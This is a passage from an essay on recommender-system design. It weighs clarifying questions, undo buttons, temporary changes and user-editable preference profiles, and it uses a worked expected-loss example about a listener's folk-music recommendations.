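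But real people may ignore the questions, as MovieLens members did with 98.8% of prompts. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explores training assistants to keep their questions within the effort users choose to put in. An app could likewise ask only about changes that would affect months of suggestions.

Letting people undo a change can make a question unnecessary. When simulated users could correct REVOIR's answers in a question-answering task, it asked less and relied more on their corrections. But corrections work only if people know that something is wrong. Suppose the app plays less folk and adds an undo button, and using the button counts as a loss of 1 for the listener. If she had been steering and trusts the button, she can get her songs back. If she wrongly expects dull covers, she has no reason to press it, and her loss remains 10. If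 all three explanations are equally likely, the button reduces the expected loss from updating from 5.33 to 3.67, but the expected loss from not updating is only 2.67.

The app could also make the change temporary by restoring a few well-chosen folk songs after two weeks. Suppose this reduces the loss from a mistaken update to 3 if the listener has a false belief, and causes a loss of 1 if she really no longer likes folk. Together with the undo button, it lowers the expected loss to (1 + 3 + 1)/3 = 1.67, which is better than holding. But someone whose values have changed must keep rejecting what she no longer wants. The undo button also can't protect someone like Bob, because he won't want to press it once he has been influenced.

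A third option is to let people see and edit what the system has inferred. If the app shows the listener a note that she likes folk less than before, she can replace it with "I like folk, but no more than three songs a day." Setting the limit directly gives her less reason to skip songs she likes. Nearly half of Kirk and colleagues' participants edited their descriptions when invited to, but fewer would probably open a settings page unprompted.

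People can also exaggerate in their edits, as they can in surveys, and seeing the profile may influence what they want. An edit can also become outdated, so the app shouldn't follow it forever. If the listener sets a limit of three folk songs a day and then skips all three every day for a month, the app should ask whether she still wants them.
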